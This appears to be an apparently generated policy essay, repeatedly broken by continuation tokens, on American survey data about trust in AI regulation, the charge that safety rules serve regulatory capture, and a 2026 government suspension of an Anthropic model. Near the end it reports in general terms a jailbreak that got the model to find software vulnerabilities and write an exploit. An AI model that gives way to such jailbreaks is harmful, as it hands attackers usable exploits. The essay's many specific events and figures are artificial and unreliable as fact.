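| Government to regulate AI effectively | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
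| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

The obvious explanation is that Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026. Many people probably take "the U.S. government" to mean whoever is running it. In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), a survey of confidence in American institutions, 74% of Republicans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the presidency, compared with 4% of Democrats.

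The timing fits too. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* cites a Pew survey from March 2025 in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. By then, Trump had been in office for about two months and had done little on AI apart from rescinding Biden's order.

Democrats may have lost confidence because of policy as well as party loyalty. They are more likely than Republicans to want stricter regulation, so the repeal of Biden's order gave them a substantive reason. These surveys can't separate dislike of Trump from dislike of his AI policy.

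Opinions of AI companies have also split by party, though less sharply. Republicans and Democrats viewed these companies about equally well in 2024. Since then, Republicans have become more favourable and Democrats much less favourable, according to an annual Axios Harris poll on corporate reputations reported by The Washington Times (2026). Perhaps people now associate the companies with an administration that favours deregulation.

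A change of president evidently shifts opinion by ten or twenty points, but a majority of both parties lacks confidence in the government to regulate AI whoever is in office. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 54% of Democrats lacked confidence, and in 2026, under a Republican, 61% of Republicans did. Even among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, only 57% told Fox News that they had confidence in the government to regulate AI.

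### Why people want rules from a regulator they distrust

Many people who want AI regulated also distrust the government that would regulate it. Pew found that 67% lacked confidence in government, and around the same time the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought government had done too little to regulate AI. The two shares add up to 132%, so if both samples represent the country, at least 32% of adults hold both views. Among Democrats, the figures were 74% and 77%, so at least 51% hold both. These are minimums, and the true overlaps are probably larger.

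**They expect regulation to be too weak.** People who say that government can't regulate AI effectively may fear that it will do too much or too little. The Annenberg survey suggests that they mostly fear it will do too little, because only 8% of adults said that government had done too much. Even if all of those adults lacked confidence in government, they would make up only about an eighth of the 67% who did, and the rest must think that it has done too little or about the right amount, or have no opinion. Democrats, the more doubtful party, were also much more likely than Republicans to say "too little", by 77% to 53%. For people who want stronger rules, low confidence and a demand for more regulation are the same complaint. Still, the question was about what government has done so far, and some people who want it to do more may also worry about how it would use new powers.

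**People distrust companies even more than the government.** Pew found that 67% of respondents lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. Because these are different jobs, the lower figure for companies doesn't show that people trust them more. A person could easily think that officials are incompetent and companies selfish, and so reasonably want officials to try to regulate AI.

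Comparisons of companies and government in the same role are more useful, and companies usually do worse in them. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 49% of adults wanted government to have the final say when it disagrees with an AI company about safety, while 16% wanted the company to have it. In an October 2026 survey of 2,980 adults on data centres, 71% did not trust big technology companies "at all" to act in society's interest, and 59% said the same of the national government. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) describes this distrust of technology companies as a key predictor of wanting more regulation.

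It is less certain that distrust of companies causes the demand for regulation, because Lundgren and Tallberg found that neither trust in technology firms nor trust in government predicted support for regulating AI. Their result conflicts with the October survey's, perhaps because they asked whether AI requires regulation at all, while the survey asked Americans whether their government was doing too little. Anthropic found a pattern similar to Lundgren and Tallberg's among the 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home. They trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than the general public did, but 74% of them wanted government involved in AI, compared with 71% of Americans overall.

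**They trust rules more than officials.** People might welcome a law that every company must follow but not want an official to decide case by case. The Verasight poll seems at first to support this. It found 89% support for mandatory disclosure of safety-test results, which leaves officials little to decide, and 80% support for letting the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. But only 49% wanted the government to have the final say in disputes, and only 30% trusted it more than Anthropic to judge whether a particular model was safe. That last question was asked a week after the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

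Most of that decline, however, comes from people who were unsure. The policy questions had no "not sure" option, whereas 35% were unsure who should have the final say, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the Anthropic case to judge. Among people who did choose a side, 75% chose government on disputes in general and 68% did in the Anthropic case. Those shares are lower than 80%, so the distinction between rules and discretion may explain some of the decline, but it can't explain much.

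Americans rate most national institutions poorly, so when pollsters ask about government and AI, some people are probably expressing their general view of government. In Gallup's June survey, 9% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in Congress, 20% in large technology companies and 28% in banks. Trust in government as a source of information has also fallen. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports that less than half of adults trust what government agencies tell them.

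The change between the parties is strong evidence for this explanation. It also makes the puzzle less strange, because people can rate an institution poorly and still want it. For example, only 28% of Americans had much confidence in the medical system, but people still go to the doctor. Mood alone doesn't explain why people want more regulation of AI in particular, so it is best combined with the explanation that people expect government to be too weak, which has the most direct evidence.

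### Who people would rather have in charge

In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, eight in ten favoured a careful approach to AI, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Respondents were more divided on who should oversee the technology, with 28% choosing the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation.

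The industry came first mostly because Fox News listed Congress, the states and the president as separate answers. Together, these parts of government got 61%, more than twice the industry's share. The poll shows that voters disagree about which part of government should act, not that they prefer companies to regulate themselves.

However, women and younger voters tended to prefer that the industry monitor its own AI systems, even though they were also more likely than average to want caution. Some of them may have chosen the industry because it understands the technology, whatever they think of its motives.

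Whether people favor the federal government or the states also depends on the wording of the question. States narrowly beat Congress in the Fox News poll, but when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether "the federal government" or state governments should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and a third were not sure. The word "Congress" may explain part of the difference, since few people have confidence in Congress.

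Whenever pollsters include independent experts as an option, people choose them most often. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, people could choose more than one answer to who should test AI systems and who should write the rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted government to do it and 37% wanted each company to do it. For writing the rules, 54% chose government and 53% chose companies working together, but only 16% would let each company write its own.

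| Survey | Task | Independent experts | Government | Companies | International bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Test AI systems before release | 72% | 48% | 37% (each company) | — |
| Vigers and Lall | Write the rules | — | 54% | 53% jointly, 16% separately | — |
| Navigator Research | Regulate AI (choose three) | 48% | 33% (new federal agency) | 21% | 21% |
| Anthropic | Decide how AI is developed and used | 43% | 20% federal, 19% state and local | 15% | 20% |
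| Balara | Oversee AI (choose one) | — | 26% states, 24% Congress, 11% president | 28% | — |
| Verasight | Have the final say in safety disputes | — | 49% | 16% | — |

*A dash means that the source gives no figure.*

Percentages in different rows are not comparable because some pollsters allowed several answers and others only one. Within rows, experts rank first wherever they appear, and government ranks ahead of companies in every row if the parts of government listed separately in the Fox News poll are added together. Government's smallest lead is on rule-making, where it was one point ahead of companies working together. People apparently object less to industry-wide standards than to each company setting its own.

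When Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked Americans which bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, a third put "a new federal agency" similar to the Food and Drug Administration among their top three. Existing parts of government usually do worse, perhaps because people already dislike their records. 17% trusted none of the bodies on the list.

The preference for experts predates today's chatbots. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of opinion research, describes a survey by Zhang and Dafoe, published in 2020, in which Americans trusted university researchers and the US military most to develop AI. Respondents trusted technology companies more than government institutions. But the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies fell from 32% in 2020 to 20% in 2026, according to Gallup.

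The experts' lead may overstate how much people would trust them in practice, because the pollsters called only the experts "independent," a flattering word, and did not say who would choose or pay them. If companies hired their own evaluators, or if the White House picked them, many people might trust them less. Experts also cannot fine a company or stop a release unless a law gives them that power.

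The results fit a division of labour in which experts test the models and government enforces the rules. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed. Such a requirement needs an independent body to set the standards and a government to impose them.

### Trust in other countries

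Americans trust their government on AI less than people in most other countries trust theirs. Pew surveyed 25 countries between January and April 2025, and *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. According to The Living Library's repost of Pew's findings, trust was highest in India (89%), Indonesia (74%) and Israel (72%). It was lowest in Greece (22%).

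Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares a different set of countries and ranks the United States last. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with an average of 54% across all the countries and 81% in Singapore. The American figure in Pew's survey must have been higher, since 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats expressed some trust. The exact level is uncertain, but both comparisons put the United States well below countries such as Indonesia.

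Pew also asked people about foreign regulators. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) gives these medians across the 25 countries:

| Regulator | Trust it to regulate AI effectively | Do not trust it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

In the nine EU countries surveyed, a median of 54% trusted the EU, only slightly more than the median of 48% in the other countries. Most of the AI Act's duties had not yet taken effect when Pew ran the survey, so people were probably judging the EU's general reputation more than its record on AI.

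Trust in government over companies also depends on what the AI is for. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, Britons and Germans were among those who preferred government to write the rules. On average across all seven countries, people preferred government for AI in policing and warfare but not for AI in the workplace, where companies already make most of the decisions.

These international results may also help explain why Americans want rules from a regulator they distrust. Support for regulating AI was among the highest in the United States and among the lowest in India, although Indians trust their own country on AI more than people in any other country Pew surveyed trust theirs. If trust in government made people want regulation, we would expect the opposite. Two countries can't establish a general rule, and India and the United States differ in many other ways, but the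 comparison fits the idea that people who are confident in their government see less need to demand new rules from it.

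## The charge that safety rules protect the largest companies

Most people who distrust AI companies want government to regulate them more. Some prominent critics of AI safety rules oppose them out of the same distrust. They think the largest companies are asking for rules in order to shut out smaller rivals.

### What regulatory capture means

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the industry it governs, or that industry's largest firms, instead of the public. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often want regulation because a government can do things for established firms that they cannot do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) uses a stricter definition, which requires that the industry bring about this result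 on purpose and that the regulation consistently favour it.

By that standard capture is hard to prove, and people often use the term for other things. Lobbying is capture only if the resulting rule serves the companies at the public's expense. Charities and trade unions lobby too, and lawmakers sometimes need facts that only companies have. A rule can also hurt small firms by accident, because lawmakers did not consider what the paperwork would cost a company with ten employees. The harm to competition may be just as great, but it should be easier to fix if no large company planned it or wants to keep it.

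Capture also differs from using warnings as marketing, where a company calls its product dangerous to make it sound powerful. A company could do either without the other, since this kind of marketing doesn't require wanting a law and capturing a regulator doesn't require frightening anybody. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for required testing in June 2026, Axios expected critics to accuse him of using warnings as marketing as well. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) describes "existential risk" as Anthropic's marketing department.

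### The argument, with numbers

The charge against AI safety rules goes roughly like this:

1. Large companies can bear the cost of complying more easily than their rivals.
2. They know this, so they ask for rules and help to write them.
3. The rules therefore reduce competition more than they reduce danger.
4. So lawmakers should reject them.

Large companies have an advantage because many compliance costs are fixed. Testing whether a model can help to make a bioweapon costs about the same whether a thousand people will use the model or a billion. Suppose that tests, outside evaluators and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's sales were running at $65 billion a year in August. That $20 million would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue but 40% of the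 revenue of a developer with $50 million in sales, a share 1,300 times as large.

Now add an exemption for any developer with revenue under $500 million:

| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost without exemption | Cost with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Mid-sized developer | $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Small developer | $50 million | 40% | 0% |

The exemption removes the small developer's entire burden, but the mid-sized developer, probably the more serious competitor, still pays a share more than 100 times Anthropic's. A developer just under the $500 million threshold would also have a reason to stay below it. Lawmakers could make the increase in burden more gradual by requiring lighter tests for less capable models. Amodei says Anthropic has argued for this in talks with the White House and with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre.

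A start-up with only one model may also run out of cash during a two-month wait for test results, while a company with several products can manage the delay.

Some evidence from privacy law suggests that rules can favour large firms in this way. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 websites used. Within a week of the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, taking effect in 2018, websites had cut their use of these suppliers for EU visitors by 15%. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration in that market rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

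Most of that effect faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising suppliers. The GDPR also covers businesses of almost every size, while most of the AI rules under debate exempt small developers. The study is good evidence that large firms can gain from regulation, but it doesn't show that they planned to.

### From licences to the charge against Anthropic

The charge became common after 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier and was well ahead of its rivals, so the timing seemed to suit the company. But six days later OpenAI wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build less capable models without licences or audits.

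Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that October that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI. He said they were stirring up fear of human extinction, and that lobbyists were using this fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. He warned that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI.

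LeCun's employer, Meta, also had an interest, since it was giving away its Llama models and a licensing law could have stopped that. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. His case shows that the warnings weren't just a corporate invention, though companies may still have used them to seek rules that protected their own position.

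Altman had changed his position by May 2025, when he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. If licences would have protected OpenAI, it is odd that he stopped supporting them while the company was still one of the leaders. Perhaps the protection was never worth the loss of freedom, or perhaps the new administration's dislike of regulation made asking for licences pointless.

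By then Anthropic had become the main target. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. Amodei answered that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted developers with revenue below $500 million, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. That is a fair point about start-ups that build products on Claude, but not about those developing competing models.

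### Anthropic's plan and the "DMV for AI"

Anthropic's June 2026 plan, which would let the government block a release, went much further than SB 53. Amodei wanted to base AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A government agency or government-authorised private organisations could test the models. Amodei also treats capture as a danger. He notes that the East India Company took on some of the powers of a state, and argues that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI.

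The "Pacing the Frontier" letter followed on 28 July. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to control the speed of AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics quickly accused them of regulatory capture. Others asked why the industry needed the government to stop work it could stop itself.

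The usual answer is that a company that slows down alone may lose its place to one that doesn't. The signatories were also employees, not companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list from the first day, lists 1,134 signatories, including 267 who signed anonymously and so probably weren't seeking publicity. Still, many employees of AI companies own shares in their employers, so a law that shut out rivals could make them richer too.

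The argument resumed in August on the podcast *All-In*, which Sacks co-hosts. Gavin Baker, an investor, said several people had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture and later wrote that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues. He predicted long waits for approval and a handicap against China. Kahn reports that Sacks summed up the dispute by saying Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks's side thinks it is too powerful to centralise.

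Amodei called this a false choice. He argued that AI concentrates power regardless of the law, because the best models need enormous computing power. He wrote that fair procedures can spread power out, much as courts protect the weak better than mob justice does. He also said that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones.

Kahn sided with Amodei on regulation, using San Francisco's restaurants as a comparison. They must follow many rules, which large chains probably find easier than family businesses do, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that safety rules and competition can coexist. It is less reassuring about frontier AI, which has so few serious competitors that losing even one would matter.

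### Slowing the frontier

A speed limit raises a different problem from a test, because competing firms that agree to slow down are behaving somewhat like a cartel. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
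3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. Amodei acknowledged that the second would be "legally challenging" in places and need government support.

Sacks attacked that request. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop pretending that government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also rejected an approval process that would replace product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker. Sacks had a point about antitrust. Governments have good reason to forbid companies from agreeing to release less, because such agreements can protect profits whether or not they also make the world safer.

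Whether pacing would help the leaders depends on who has to slow down. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If a rule delays only the leader by three months, its lead falls by half. If the rule delays both equally, the leader keeps its lead, and neither has to spend as much competing with the other.

In his August reply, Amodei said the version that limits only the best models "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs". But he wrote in his September essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time to work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The two statements are hard to reconcile unless he meant only that the leaders would keep their positions relative to each other, an outcome that should worry smaller competitors.

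Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allowed that the call for pacing may be sincere, but noted that extra time would also help the frontier companies strategically. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and had been profitable for two consecutive quarters. Unlike Sacks, Karpf concluded that the industry should not regulate itself. He thought the existing race between a few companies with almost no restrictions was likely to lead to the worst outcomes.

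### The delay of 30 November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had taken some steps on its own, including delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model follows human intentions and values). In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart; six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead.

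Anthropic had gone public only 11 days before the announcement, raising $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened afterward. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security.

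One morning's rise in the share price is weak evidence that the delay was marketing. Investors may have been reacting to other news, and the rise doesn't show that Anthropic expected caution to raise the price. The delay also can't be regulatory capture by itself, because it binds only Anthropic. The essay's proposals for legislation are a better place to look for evidence of capture.

The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay calling for shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. Lotz (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantages of slowing down.

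Several of the critics who responded thought Anthropic was doing too little, rather than protecting itself from competition. Amodei had proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to develop the next one, but Anthropic would try only 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomed Amodei's essay but wanted a pause in AI research and an international agreement. If these critics are right, the rule is too weak to constrain Anthropic and would fail on safety whether or not it also hurt competitors.

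### Who would pay under the actual thresholds

Several of the main American laws burden large developers more than small ones, contrary to the claim that safety rules fall hardest on small developers. Only three models had passed the compute threshold in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act by May 2026, according to an estimate CSIS cites, so the laws' full duties fell on at most three developers. Those duties are mild, so they gave smaller competitors only a slight advantage.

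Amodei exaggerates a little when he says SB 53 completely exempts companies below the revenue threshold. A smaller developer that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP must still report serious safety incidents to California and publish some basic information about the model. But these duties cost much less than a testing programme, and few small companies can afford such a large training run.

Other rules can apply to smaller companies. The EU AI Act has no revenue or spending threshold, so a young company could fall under its strictest tier before it has much revenue. SB 1047 based its threshold on training cost, not sales. For a developer at that $100 million threshold, the hypothetical $20 million expense would have added a fifth to the cost of training.

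Anthropic's plan would cover a developer that spends $1 billion on research even if it sells nothing. A new laboratory with rich investors could have to pay for tests long before it earned any money. Even if the tests cost $20 million, that would be 2% of a $1 billion research budget, which is unlikely to decide whether the laboratory survives. The plan could put some pressure on well-funded challengers but would have little effect on ordinary start-ups.

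As computing power gets cheaper, more companies will be able to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, so a law based on compute alone will gradually cover smaller developers. A revenue test prevents most of this. Large companies may also gain indirectly, for example if banks and government agencies start to buy only models that have passed an official test. An exempt developer might then take the test voluntarily and pay the full $20 million.

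### What large companies lobby for

The largest AI companies have mostly opposed strict safety rules, which they should want if the rules protected them. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and Anthropic gave it only lukewarm support after winning changes. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. Investors and technology executives, including Brockman, have put more than $100 million into a political fund that opposes strict state rules.

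Amodei wrote in August 2026 that six months earlier most of the industry had been pushing for preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws, with no apparent federal rules to replace them. Companies have many reasons to want this, including the cost of following fifty sets of rules, but it would be odd for firms to campaign for it if they saw strict regulation as their best protection from competitors.

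So if companies are capturing AI policy, they are more likely to be weakening rules than tightening them. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* after interviewing 17 AI policy experts. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, which means influencing which problems lawmakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research.

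The seventeen interviews record what informed people suspect but can't establish how often it happens. They also predate Congress's current bills on testing. Agenda-setting is still worth taking seriously because it could happen even if every company is sincere. If lawmakers learn about AI mostly from frontier developers, they may focus on the dangers those developers study and neglect others, such as harm to workers.

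Anthropic's draft bill is a recent example of a company trying to limit the rules it asks for. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), under the draft the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

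Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, lists further weaknesses:

- Evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model. The court would consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, but the bill didn't tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.
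- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe.
- The bill would override state laws on frontier AI, and would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Nearly everything in this list would help large developers, including Anthropic, but none of it would do much to shut out small competitors. Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests were winning out over its safety concerns, though he also suggested that it was protecting itself from an administration that had already used its powers against the company. Both explanations could be true, and Anthropic would benefit even if it acted out of fear.

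An Anthropic spokesperson defended the bill as a version of the framework the company had promoted since June. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

The November essay was stricter. Ortutay reports that Amodei now called for mandatory tests by government agencies or by outside organisations they license. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted a law mainly to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for that. But until Anthropic publishes a revised bill, no one can check whether its legal text matches the essay.

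### Does a suspect motive make a rule wrong?

Large companies might gain from a rule that is also good for everyone else. The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar case in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported the same bans because they could sell illegal alcohol while the shops were closed. We can't tell from the bootleggers' profits whether the bans reduced drunkenness.

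The same is true of a test for bioweapons. People need protection from a model that can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, whether Amodei is sincere or wants to shut out competitors. A test that can't detect such a model is useless, even if everyone who proposed it is sincere.

Motives matter when outsiders can't check the facts. Frontier companies know more than anyone else about what their unreleased models can do, so lawmakers often have to rely on their word. The companies' interest in the outcome is a good reason to want independent evidence. The other side has interests too, since investors in young AI companies may lose money if regulation slows those companies down.

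There is little evidence for or against the claim that the rules will reduce competition more than danger. Nobody has yet run a mandatory testing scheme for frontier models long enough to measure its benefits. Amodei himself gives the critics some support. He says that if a company writes a fixed list of requirements, those that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of its compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks may not be on the list at all. He admits that Anthropic's voluntary safety rules have repeatedly had this problem. A law would be harder to correct than a company policy, and a large developer could survive the wasted effort more easily than a small one, so rules of this kind would reduce competition more than danger.

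Even then, lawmakers could address the problem without rejecting all the rules. They could exempt small developers, fund the evaluators with public money or a levy on large companies, and let a regulator drop tests that prove useless. Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which lets developers release a model without anyone's permission. But liability mostly works after the harm has happened, and a start-up may not have the money to compensate thousands of victims. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, which seems more sensible for dangers that could kill many people at once.

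The details of such laws could soon matter more. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that their leaders have joined calls for an AI safety bill.

### What the public thinks of corporate influence

Americans are suspicious of corporate influence in general. In a Pew Research Center survey from February 2024, 78% of adults said that social media companies had too much power and influence in politics. The AI Policy Institute's first poll, in July 2023, found that 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. But neither question was about whether safety rules protect large companies, and people can hold these views without believing that they do.

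Other results suggest that most people don't see regulation as a favour to the industry. If they did, those who distrust technology companies most should be the least keen on new rules. In the October 2026 survey on data centres, people who distrusted the companies more were more keen on new rules, and Lundgren and Tallberg found no relationship between the two. Amodei seems to be right that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power.

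The public may even worry too little about regulatory capture when companies write AI rules together. In the 2025 Gallup survey, Americans were much more willing to accept this than to let each company write its own rules, probably because they imagined companies checking one another. An economist would worry more about joint rules. Companies can go easy on themselves under either arrangement, but writing rules together also lets them make business harder for companies outside the group.

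## Objections to government deciding which models are released

A government with the power to stop dangerous AI models could also use it to stop safe ones, for bad reasons or without explaining why. Americans had a real case to debate in June 2026, when a federal directive led Anthropic to switch off its newest models three days after releasing them.

### Five complaints about officials

Critics say that officials are incompetent, partisan and secretive, and that they would use their power to control speech and keep the strongest models for the state. Some rules are much more open to these complaints than others.

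| Complaint | Most exposed rules | Least exposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Officials can't judge the danger | Licensing, and review with power to block | Duties to publish safety plans or report incidents |
| Officials reward friends and punish enemies | Export controls, choice of approved users, informal requests | Fixed criteria for every developer |
| Officials act in secret | Classified tests and unpublished voluntary schemes | Laws with public criteria and written decisions |
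| Officials control speech | Licensing, and limits on publishing weights | Tests only for weapons and cyberattacks |
| Officials keep strong models for the state | Early government access, vetted access | Review by testers who have no other use for the model |

Fixing one problem can make another worse. The National Security Agency (NSA) probably has the best technical staff of any agency that could test models, but it is also one of the most secretive. A panel of university scientists would be easier for the public to monitor, but might know much less about what foreign hackers can do.

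### The shutdown of 12 June

President Trump set up voluntary review on 2 June, less than two weeks after he postponed a ceremony because he feared that a similar policy would dull America's technological edge, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). A commentator quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* thought the order was a mistake and that classifying the details was "egregious". The commentator noted that the review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30, but still called the order a fairly major win for the administration's safety faction.

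The White House denied that it was overseeing AI models. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, it called such oversight "government overreach" that would chill free speech and innovation.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different power to stop a model. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few cybersecurity partners. That Friday, it received a Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees, from using either model. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the directive gave no details of the security concern.

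Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had also argued in June that nobody can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all releases.

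The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with the tests and a share of its computing power.

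If Anthropic's tests are right, the directive removed a popular model for something other models could already do. That would support the complaint about incompetence. But most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down the danger, and the government may have known things it didn't share.

The government seems to have used its own experts poorly. CAISI, its AI testing centre, belongs to the same Commerce Department that issued the directive. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Transformer objected that the decision was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for danger. More money might help, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the June order relied on existing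 funds and left unclear who should do much of the technical work.

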